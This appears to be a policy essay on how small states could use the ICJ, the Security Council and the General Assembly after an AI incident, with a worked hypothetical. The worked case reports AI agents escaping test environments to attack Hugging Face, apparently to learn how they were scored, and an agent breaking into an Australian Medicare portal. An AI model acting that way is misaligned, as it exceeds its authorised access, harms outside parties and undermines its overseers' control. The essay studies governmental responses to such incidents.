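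The atrocities of the 1990s probably did more to create the International Criminal Court than Robinson's arguments about drug trafficking, a crime the court cannot try. But because of his request, lawyers were already drafting a statute when governments suddenly wanted one. A small state that drafts a text on AI incidents now could benefit in the same way after a serious accident.

In July 2003 the United States suspended military aid to Trinidad and Tobago and 34 other countries because they had joined the International Criminal Court and had not agreed to shield Americans from it.

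### Vanuatu and the climate opinion

The campaign for an advisory opinion on climate change began in 2019 with law students in the Pacific (Northeastern University School of Law, *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, 2026). Vanuatu's government adopted their idea and spent about two years building support for it. Palau had announced a similar plan in 2011 but never brought it to a vote.

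On 29 March 2023 the Assembly agreed by consensus to ask the International Court of Justice what international law requires of states on climate change. The resolution had 132 co-sponsors, according to *UNGA Resolution*, a page by the students' organisation PISFCC. The Court answered on 23 July 2025, almost 28 months later.

All the judges agreed that states have a duty to prevent significant harm to the environment and to cooperate in good faith to protect the climate, according to United Nations University's *Request for an Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2024). A state that breaks these obligations may have to end the breach, promise not to repeat it and compensate those it has injured.

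The opinion is not binding, and so far it has been more useful in court than in diplomacy. A policy adviser quoted in Down To Earth's *US opposes, India and 27 nations abstain* said that at least two national or regional court judgments had reflected it within six months. At the 2025 climate talks in Belém, however, Saudi Arabia called any mention of it in the final texts a "red, red line", according to The Indian Express' *US, Russia vote against climate resolution on greenhouse emissions at UN*. An opinion on AI would probably also help a state more in court than in negotiations with the host government.

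### How to ask for an advisory opinion

A state cannot request an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice by itself. Article 96 of the UN Charter lets the General Assembly or the Security Council ask the Court about "any legal question". Other UN bodies can ask about their own work if the Assembly has authorised them. In all, five UN organs and 16 specialised agencies can make requests, according to Power Law Africa's *UN General Assembly requests advisory opinion from International Court of Justice* (2023).

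For a small state that wants an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice, the General Assembly is almost always the right body to request it. The Security Council has requested only one, about Namibia in 1970. The Court may reject a specialised agency's question if it falls outside the agency's work. In 1996 it refused for that reason to tell the World Health Organization whether using nuclear weapons was lawful, but on the same day it answered a similar question from the Assembly.

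A request through the Assembly has five steps:

1. The sponsors draft a resolution containing the exact question and look for co-sponsors.
2. The Assembly votes. In practice it has not needed two-thirds, since it adopted the request on nuclear weapons in 1994 by 78 votes to 43.
3. The UN Secretary-General sends the question to the Court. In the climate case this took two weeks, as the International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2023) shows.
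4. The Court invites states and international organisations to submit written statements and then to speak at hearings.
5. The judges decide whether to answer, and publish their opinion.

The Court may decline a request, but it has never declined one from the Assembly. No state has a veto at any stage.

### A question on frontier AI

A small state could propose this question:

> What are the obligations of a State under international law to prevent artificial intelligence systems that private companies develop or operate in its territory from causing significant harm in other States?

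The question is about existing law, which the Court can interpret. If the Assembly asked whether governments should license frontier AI, it would be asking the judges to choose a policy. The word "significant" comes from environmental law and excludes minor nuisances. The question doesn't mention "frontier" systems because the judges would then have to define them, and their definition would soon be out of date.

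It also names no country, which should make it easier to support. If it concerned a particular American company, the United States could object that the Assembly was putting a bilateral dispute before the Court without American consent. Britain raised that objection over the Chagos Islands, which Mauritius claimed. The Court answered anyway in 2019, but it is still better to avoid the objection.

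Vanuatu also asked what legal consequences follow when a state breaks its obligations. A similar second question would help a victim seeking compensation, but would probably lose votes. The sponsors could leave it out if support looked weak.

The sponsors also risk getting an answer they dislike. In the 1996 nuclear weapons case, the judges split seven to seven on the central point, and the president's casting vote settled that the Court could not say whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake. If the Court found that no firm duty yet applied to AI, host governments would quote the opinion for years.

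### What the climate opinion supports, and where the analogy fails

The climate opinion would help most with harm caused by private companies. The Court held that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private emitters. The state answers for its own lack of "due diligence", which means reasonable care given what it knows and can do, and not for the company's conduct. A government that let an AI company test dangerous agents without any safeguards might breach the same kind of duty, even if no official knew about the particular test.

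As early as 1941, an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a private smelter that damaged land in the United States. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights.

It may be easier to prove who caused the damage in an AI case than in a climate case. Linking one country's emissions to one flood is difficult because every country emits greenhouse gases. An AI agent's intrusion may involve a single developer and logs that record it.

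But the analogy has serious weaknesses. The duty to prevent environmental harm across borders has decades of treaties and judgments behind it, while governments disagree about whether a similar duty binds them in cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed only on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyber operations. Britain said in 2021 that state practice did not yet support a binding rule of this kind.

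The Court could also rely on climate treaties that nearly every state had joined, including the Paris Agreement. No comparable treaty exists on AI, so judges would have to base their answer mostly on general principles, which would give a sceptical government much more room to disagree.

Due diligence also depends on what a state could foresee. Climate scientists agree on the main causes and effects of warming, but the UN's scientific panel on AI has not estimated how likely a severe loss of control is. A victim would therefore have a better case over the kind of break-in an AI agent has already carried out than over a future catastrophe. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, a host government can hardly claim that an agent's escape from its test environment was unforeseeable.

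### The Marshall Islands' failed lawsuits

The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. In April 2014 the Marshall Islands filed cases at the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed states, arguing that they had failed to negotiate disarmament in good faith. Only India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom had accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction, so only those three cases went ahead.

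The Court dismissed all three cases on 5 October 2016 without deciding whether the countries had broken the law. It can rule only on a dispute that already exists when a state files its case. The majority held that a dispute existed only if the respondent knew, or could not have been unaware, that the Marshall Islands opposed its position.

Two months before suing, the Marshall Islands said at a conference in Mexico, which Britain did not attend, that nuclear-armed states were failing to meet their legal obligations. It relied partly on this speech in its case, but the majority found the speech too general because it did not say what any one country had done wrong.

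The judges in the British case split eight to eight, and the president's casting vote decided it. The dissenting judges had a good argument that the disagreement was obvious by the time the two sides were in court, but a small state that wants to sue over an AI incident should not depend on winning that argument.

Before filing anything, a state should write to the host government. The letter should describe the incident, name the obligation the government has broken, say what it should do and give a date for a reply. A speech in the Security Council about "irresponsible AI developers" could be too general, which was the Marshall Islands' mistake.

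The Gambia was more careful in 2019. It sent Myanmar a diplomatic note about the treatment of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and filed its case a month later, having received no reply. In 2022 the Court found that a dispute existed, partly because the note's accusations were serious enough to call for a reply.

Some governments want more warning than that. In February 2017 Britain changed the terms on which it accepts the Court's jurisdiction, and states must now give it six months' notice of a claim.

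Even with a good letter, a state with a complaint about American or Chinese companies would struggle to establish the Court's jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of that jurisdiction during the Nicaragua case, and China has no such acceptance in force. The complaining state would need a treaty that gives the Court jurisdiction over the particular dispute. No treaty on frontier AI does so, though a few states may have an older friendship treaty with a usable clause. For most other states, an advisory opinion is the only way to get the Court to consider the issue.

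### Pressure on small states

In 2026, Vanuatu proposed an Assembly resolution to follow up the climate opinion. The US State Department told all its embassies and consulates that it "strongly objects", and the administration urged other governments to press Vanuatu to withdraw the text, according to AP's *UN votes to support strong action on climate change despite US efforts* (2026).

Vanuatu kept going, but the sponsors removed an international register of climate damage from the draft to win more votes. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 20 May by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. The sponsors came from several regions and included Barbados, Kenya, the Netherlands and Singapore, according to the Vanuatu Prime Minister's Office's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution On ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026). Such a broad group makes a proposal harder to defeat by pressuring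 one government.

Panama and Liberia, both elected members of the Security Council, took opposite sides on the General Assembly resolution backing the World Court's climate opinion. Panama co-sponsored the draft, according to the sponsors' list in the UN General Assembly's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2026). Liberia voted against it with the United States, according to Reuters' *UN backs world court climate opinion; US among few to oppose*. Climate votes don't predict AI votes very well, but this one is another reason not to count on Liberia's support for a complaint about an American company.

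*How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) looks for evidence of pressure in American aid to developing countries between 1946 and 2001. It compares each country's aid during its Council term with its aid at other times, allowing for worldwide and regional trends. It uses the number of New York Times articles about the Council to separate important years from quiet ones.

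American aid rose by an average of 59 per cent while a country was on the Security Council. That estimate is statistically weak, meeting only a looser significance threshold than researchers usually apply. The timing of the increases is more convincing. Aid rose by nearly 170 per cent in the most newsworthy third of years and did not rise in quiet ones. It increased in the year a country won its seat and fell back soon after the country left.

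Countries cannot easily choose to serve during a crisis, so this pattern is hard to explain except by the value of their votes. The size of the effect is much less certain. Given the standard error, the increase in important years could be anywhere from about 14 per cent to more than 500 per cent.

Another team checked related findings by shuffling the years in which countries served on the Council. If aid had jumped by similar amounts during these imaginary terms, the jumps during real terms would have been weak evidence that a Council seat brings more aid. *Foreign aid funnel?*, the team's article in Research & Politics, reports that the test "largely validates existing findings".

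In *Bilateral or Multilateral?*, Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2021) collected 36,550 votes on 2,530 Council proposals to test whether governments earned the aid with their votes, which membership alone does not show. Members that always voted with the United States in a given year received about 42 per cent more American aid. Their loans from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank were about 51 per cent larger.

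Members that broke with the United States at least once got no such increase, but on average their American aid did not measurably fall either. This should reassure small states a little. However, something else could have influenced both votes and aid, and the governments most afraid of losing aid may never have dissented.

The extra money may not do a country much good, which a government might consider if it is offered money to abstain on AI. *Geopolitics, Aid, and Growth* (Dreher, Eichenauer and Gehring, 2018) found that aid did less for economic growth when donors committed it during a Council term. *Selling Out on the UN Security Council* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2009) estimated that members' economies shrank by 3.5 per cent, relative to those of comparable countries, over their term and the following two years.

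### Yemen's vote in 1990

Yemen is the best-known example of punishment. *Security Council resolution 678 (1990)*, adopted on 29 November 1990, authorised states to use force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Yemen and Cuba voted against it, China abstained and the other twelve members voted in favour.

An American official said Yemen's vote would be "the most expensive vote you'll ever take", according to a New York Times report quoted in MERIP's *Eventually There Can Only Be an Arab Solution* (1991). The United States then cut Yemen's aid. In *Bush Used Unscrupulous Ways for U.N. Resolution* (2002), an opinion column written twelve years later, Cohn put the loss at 70 million dollars, which she described as the entire aid package. The amount is therefore less certain than the cut itself.

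Saudi Arabia was expelling Yemeni workers before this vote, although people sometimes count the expulsion as a consequence of it. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported the expulsion of at least 400,000 Yemenis on 23 November, six days before the vote. Saudi Arabia was angry that Yemen had earlier failed to support UN action against Iraq and had criticised the foreign troops. Yemen's overall position on the war harmed it far more than this one vote did.

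The United States would rarely care as much about an AI complaint as about a war it was about to fight. It also has less aid to withhold, since it closed USAID, its main aid agency, in 2025. It can still threaten tariffs, as it did to Thailand in July 2025, and it could perhaps restrict a country's access to American chips or AI models. A small state should work out which of these measures it could withstand before it writes its first letter.

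### Why some campaigns worked

The successful governments knew their subject or found people who did. Pardo had mastered the technology and economics of the seabed, the International Law Commission did the legal work that Trinidad and Tobago could not do alone, and Vanuatu had help from students and outside lawyers. A small state could find much of the expertise it needs on AI in universities and the UN's scientific panel. It would also need a diplomat who could explain to other governments what an AI agent is.

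The Marshall Islands had excellent lawyers, but expertise was not enough when it was asking judges to rule against some of the most powerful countries in the world. Malta first got a committee, Trinidad and Tobago a study, and Vanuatu an advisory opinion. A government could support any of these without accepting the final goal. Liechtenstein also sought a modest change when it led resolution 76/262, which requires a debate after a veto but does not restrict the veto itself.

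Coalitions made small states' modest requests hard to block, but also changed them. Trinidad and Tobago wanted a court for drug traffickers, but the court that was created has no jurisdiction over drug trafficking. Vanuatu's partners dropped the damage register. If a small state cares most about one part of its AI proposal, such as warnings to affected countries, it should tell its partners early that it won't give that part up.

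Small states' achievements at the UN are easy to overrate, because people write histories of the campaigns that succeeded. Palau's failed attempt to get a climate opinion also had a sympathetic cause and a clear legal question, so timing and luck must explain some of the difference in outcome.

### Slow campaigns and fast technology

A campaign of five to fifteen years is too slow to control a particular AI system. Yann LeCun's reassuring briefing to the Security Council came only 19 months before the attack on Hugging Face. If the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice about AI in January 2027 and the case took as long as the climate case, the Court would answer in about May 2029.

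Some UN procedures are much faster, however.

| Step | Precedent | Time taken | Use for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A study committee | Malta's speech to the seabed committee | 7 weeks | Agreeing on what counts as a serious incident |
| An urgent advisory opinion | Israel's wall, 2003–2004 | 7 months | Clarifying a host state's duty of care |
| An ordinary advisory opinion | Climate change, 2023–2025 | 28 months | The same, with more time to build support |
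| A narrow treaty | Nuclear weapons on the seabed | 3 years and 3 months | Banning one use that both major powers fear |
| A broad treaty | The criminal court and the law of the sea | 9 to 15 years | A permanent institution or general rules |

These times do not include the work governments did beforehand, which took Vanuatu years. The Court moved quickly on the wall because the Assembly asked for an urgent answer, and the Assembly could ask for the same urgency on AI. Fewer states would then have time to prepare statements, which would put small governments with few lawyers at a disadvantage.

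A slow process can still produce a useful rule if the rule does not depend on today's technology. A state's duty to take reasonable care would apply to the AI systems of 2029 as well as those of 2026. A treaty that set a fixed limit on computing power could be obsolete before it entered into force. Technical limits would fit better in an annex that an expert body could update every few months.

A small state could therefore start a long campaign for general rules while using quicker procedures for immediate dangers. It would be a mistake to wait for the Court before asking a host government to secure an AI agent that is already attacking hospitals. But if no one starts the campaign until after a disaster, governments will have to write the rules in a hurry, and the countries with the AI companies will probably write most of them.

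## A worked case of an AI agent breaking into a small state's systems

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Australia dealt with OpenAI directly and announced new rules at home. There is no public sign that it asked the Security Council for a meeting. A smaller state might get less from an American company and go to the UN, where it could realistically hope for a public hearing and perhaps a General Assembly resolution.

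### The attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face. The evaluation organisation METR investigated in August and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its August report on the incident. Both companies are American, so the attack gave no government an obvious complaint against another.

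### The Medicare breach

The Australian case did cross a border, and the developer found out about it long before the victim did. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

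Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (Australian time) | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally | 54 |
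| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells reporters in New York | 96 |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney | 109 |

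OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to the hearing after Sam Altman declined to appear. Kwon said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. He also said OpenAI was reviewing tests of its agents going back to November 2025 for other breaches.

OpenAI caused most of the delay, but the Australian government took nine days to get the news from an inbox to the prime minister's office. Any state could cheaply avoid that internal delay by giving AI companies a contact who answers at all hours and can reach a minister.

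### What Australia has done since

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident. It did not publish the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post that quotes several of the recommendations. The reviewers wanted ministers to consider mandatory AI safety reporting with deadlines, and protections for developers that promptly report incidents or near misses.

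They also suggested exploring a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company could commit if its model did harm and it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm. Prosecutors would presumably not have to prove that anyone at the company wanted the break-in, so the offence would suit a case where nobody told the agent to hack anything.

Albanese also promised an AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties" and evaluate models independently. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare breach.

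Australia has made speeches at the UN and joined a declaration. On 21 September it backed the call by Finland, Norway and others for human control of frontier AI. Three days later Albanese told the General Assembly that the breach was unacceptable (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, 2026). As of early December there is no public sign of a letter to the Security Council about the breach, or of an Australian draft resolution in the Assembly.

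A letter would have been awkward to write because it is hard to call an incident a danger to international peace when Albanese called it "minor" in terms of personal privacy.

### The case for staying bilateral

Australia got much of what a complainant could want without the Council. OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force within a week of Albanese's disclosure, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). OpenAI later told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported. It had reported the Medicare breach 29 days after recording it. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches.

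Private talks also let engineers exchange details of weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet. Once one government accuses another in the Council, lawyers on both sides are likely to check every message before it is sent, which would slow the exchange.

However, Australia is a close American ally with a sizeable market, and AI companies want it to relax its copyright law. A country of 400,000 people has much less to offer. OpenAI's apology also came after Albanese had gone public in New York, so it can't be credited to private diplomacy alone.

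A small state should probably keep to bilateral talks as long as they produce records and firm dates. It should also decide in advance when to stop waiting, because a company or host government can hold friendly meetings for months without handing anything over.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into the health ministry of a small island state on 11 January 2027. It copies non-public files and leaves three hospitals without patient records for three days. The company admits a week later that the agent was its own. It offers a briefing but refuses to hand over the activity logs, and the US government calls this a matter for the company.

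The island state, the company and these events are imaginary. The Council's members and monthly presidents are the real ones due in 2027.

| Date in 2027 | Step | Likely failure | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–20 January | Preserve evidence and write to the US government | The company keeps or deletes the logs | It offers briefings but no records |
| 10–12 February | Decide what to allege | A legal argument replaces the request for logs | American replies discuss only the law |
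| 15–22 February | Choose a sponsor and a format | The sponsor withdraws, or the meeting moves behind closed doors | Repeated delays, or a suggestion of closed consultations |
| 22 February–1 March | Draft the letter and count votes | Too many members abstain | Members offer support "in principle" |
| 2–4 March | Send the letter and hold the meeting | Opponents discredit one detail | Diplomats keep asking about the same fact |
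| 5–30 March | Negotiate a draft resolution and vote on it | The text becomes general, or the United States vetoes it | Deadlines disappear and verbs weaken |
| By 13 April | Speak in the Assembly debate that follows a veto | Few governments support a resolution | All the co-sponsors come from one region |

### Preserve the evidence

The ministry's staff should copy the affected servers before repairing them, and keep every message from the company with the time it arrived. They should also ask the company in writing not to delete the agent's logs. A technical team from another country can then check the findings. The Medicare staff did not know about the breach until OpenAI told them, so a small state may depend on the company for much of its evidence.

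The ministry should also report the break-in to its own police as a crime, even if a prosecution seems unlikely, because a police file gives a government a formal reason to request records abroad. Australia's federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news report copied by the aggregator Head Topics.

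On 20 January the island state writes to Washington, asking for help getting the logs, an assurance that the agent cannot return, and a reply by 10 February. If the company then offers a second briefing instead of the logs, the island state should start looking for a sponsor before the deadline passes.

### Accuse the host state, or report a danger

A state is not normally responsible for what a private company does. The exceptions in the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which courts often follow, include companies that exercise governmental powers, or that act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. A state is also responsible for conduct it later accepts as its own.

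None of these exceptions would cover an agent that escaped during an ordinary commercial test. They might apply if the American military had directed the test.

A victim state can also draw on a case the United States won against Iran after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. In 1980 the International Court of Justice held that Iran had broken its duty to protect the embassy, even though the initial seizure was not Iran's own act. The court also held that the occupation became Iran's act after its leaders approved it and kept it going.

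The island state could similarly complain about the American government's own lack of due diligence. It would have to show that:

- international law required the United States to prevent this kind of harm;
- American officials knew, or should have known, about the risk;
- they had the means to reduce it;
- they did not take reasonable steps to do so.

The first point is the hardest to prove in cyberspace. The second is easier to prove for a state harmed in 2027 than it was for Australia, because the Medicare breach came before the attack on Hugging Face. On the fourth, the island state could cite President Trump's argument, reported by The Indian Express, that the United States needs no new AI-specific regulations, but American lawyers would reply that existing laws were enough.

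The island state could avoid this argument by reporting only a dangerous situation. But it would then have no right to be invited to speak, and the United States would have no duty to abstain from votes under Chapter VI.

The island state should probably start by reporting a dispute about the logs, without accusing the United States of breaking the law. The two governments disagree about whether Washington should help, and that is enough for a dispute. In its letter, the island state can reserve its legal rights and leave the due diligence claim for later. If the United States responds only on state responsibility, the island state should keep repeating its request for the logs, which doesn't depend on who is right about the law.

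### Choose a sponsor and a format

France is the first choice as sponsor because it convened the frontier AI briefing and has a permanent seat. Austria, which has led Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons, would be a good second choice. The island state should ask both by 15 February, which is about when members settle the programme for March.

Russia presides over the Security Council in February, and a complaint heard then would be easy to dismiss as a Russian campaign. Trinidad and Tobago takes over in March. Its government publicly supported American strikes on suspected drug boats in 2025, so it may not want to sponsor the complaint, but as president it only needs to schedule the meeting.

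A nervous sponsor will usually stall rather than refuse, either by asking for "more evidence" without saying what is missing or by suggesting a wait for a quieter month. After the second delay, the island state should turn to the other sponsor.

The sponsor may also propose discussing the case under "any other business", as members did with the cyberattack on Georgia, without Georgia present. The island state could accept this as a first step if the sponsor also agreed to a date for an open meeting. Without a date, a webcast Arria-formula meeting would be better for the island state, since its foreign minister could speak there.

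### Write the letter

The letter to the Council's president can be short:

> I write under Article 35(1) of the Charter of the United Nations. On 11 January 2027 an artificial intelligence agent entered our Ministry of Health's network without permission. It copied non-public files and left three hospitals without patient records for three days. A company based in the United States has confirmed that the agent was its own. On 20 January we asked the Government of the United States to help us obtain the agent's activity logs and to assure us that the agent could not return. We have received neither, and our two Governments disagree about whether the United States should act. If this dispute continues, it is likely to endanger international peace and security, because a government that cannot tell a failed test from an attack may respond as if it were under attack. We request an urgent public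 meeting under the item "Threats to international peace and security", and ask to take part. We propose that an independent scientist and a United Nations health official brief the Council. We reserve all our rights under international law, and ask you to circulate this letter as a document of the Council.

The third paragraph matters most, because members will want to know why three days of trouble in three hospitals concerns them. Its argument is that the same agent could have broken into the ministry of a country with missiles and a hostile neighbour, not that the island state itself would retaliate.

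The letter leaves out the company's name, which most readers will know from the press. It also makes no claim about what the agent was trying to do, since the island state cannot prove that without the logs. A short annex can set out the technical findings and how confident the investigators are in each. If diplomats keep asking about one fact, such as how many files the agent copied, the government should confirm it or remove it before sending the letter, because diplomats could spend much of the meeting on one wrong number.

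The minister's speech can be more pointed. Altman told the Council in September 2026 that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". The minister could ask why the decision to release the logs should be an exception.

### Count the votes

The island state would start with about five likely votes. China, Russia, and Trinidad and Tobago could bring the total to eight, and Zimbabwe or Colombia might supply the ninth.

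The sponsor should ask each member, "If the United States objects to the agenda, will you vote for it?" A member that says only that it supports the meeting "in principle" has not answered, and the sponsor should count it as an abstention.

With numbers this close, the safest plan is to give the United States no reason to force a vote. The sponsor could show American diplomats the neutral title and offer to invite a speaker of their choice. If they start discussing speakers, they have probably accepted that the meeting will happen. The sponsor should prepare an Arria-formula meeting if they instead start calling other members' capitals.

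### Choose a request that can survive

The island state may want publicity, a duty to report incidents, or a halt to the system that attacked it, and the best route is different for each.

| Aim | Best route | Fallback | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Open Council meeting | Arria-formula meeting or Assembly debate | Attention may last only a few days |
| A duty to report incidents | National law, then an Assembly resolution urging other states to pass similar laws | Written agreement with the company | A small market gives little leverage |
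| A halt to the system | Direct request to the company and the US government | American court | It depends on their consent or on American law |

**Publicity** needs only the meeting. A government that wants nothing more can skip the draft resolution and avoid a month of negotiations.

**A reporting duty** with a deadline that ran only from discovery would not help states learn of incidents that companies had yet to discover. A 72-hour deadline running from 12 August would have informed Australia by 15 August, almost four weeks earlier than it found out, but would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery. Companies therefore also need a duty to monitor agents during tests, which Kwon told the Australian inquiry OpenAI now does in real time. Small states could copy Australia's legislation once it exists, preferably together with their neighbours, so that a company ignoring the rules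 would have to ignore a whole region.

A halt is the least suitable thing to ask the Council for, because the United States would veto a binding order and few members would want to vote for one. Only the company or the American authorities can act quickly. The island state could ask an American court for an order against the company, though anti-hacking laws often require intent, which is hard to show for an agent that nobody told to break in. The state should also ask for something narrower than a ban on the model, such as keeping the agent offline until outside experts have checked how it escaped.

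For the Council draft, the island state should choose one modest request and decide beforehand how far it can weaken. The sentence might shrink like this:

1. "Calls upon the States concerned to exchange the agent's activity logs within 14 days."
2. "Encourages the States concerned to share relevant information."
3. "Notes the importance of international cooperation on artificial intelligence."

The second version is still worth having because it refers to this dispute and to information. The third could appear in a resolution about almost anything. If negotiators reach the third version, the sponsor should either put the second to a vote and accept a veto, or drop the resolution and ask for a follow-up meeting in April, when Britain presides, before the United States takes the chair in May.

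### Prepare the Assembly route

The island state should draft its Assembly resolution in February, before it knows whether the Council will act. If the United States vetoed the Council draft on 30 March, the Assembly would have to hold its debate by 13 April. Two weeks is too little time to write a text, get instructions from dozens of capitals and find co-sponsors.

The first governments to approach are those that joined the September 2026 declaration, including Finland, Norway, Australia and Singapore. Other victims could also help. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about its agents' activities. Some of those organisations' governments may have kept quiet because they did not want to complain alone.

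The Assembly text can go further than the Council draft. It could recommend that host governments require prompt notice to affected states, and ask the UN's scientific panel to examine incidents that victims report. The sponsors should leave compensation for later.

If the early co-sponsors are all European or all small islands, other governments may see the text as one group's project. The island state should then delay the vote until it has partners in Africa, Asia and Latin America, even if the press loses interest. It can wait because the resolution has no deadline once the Assembly has debated the veto.
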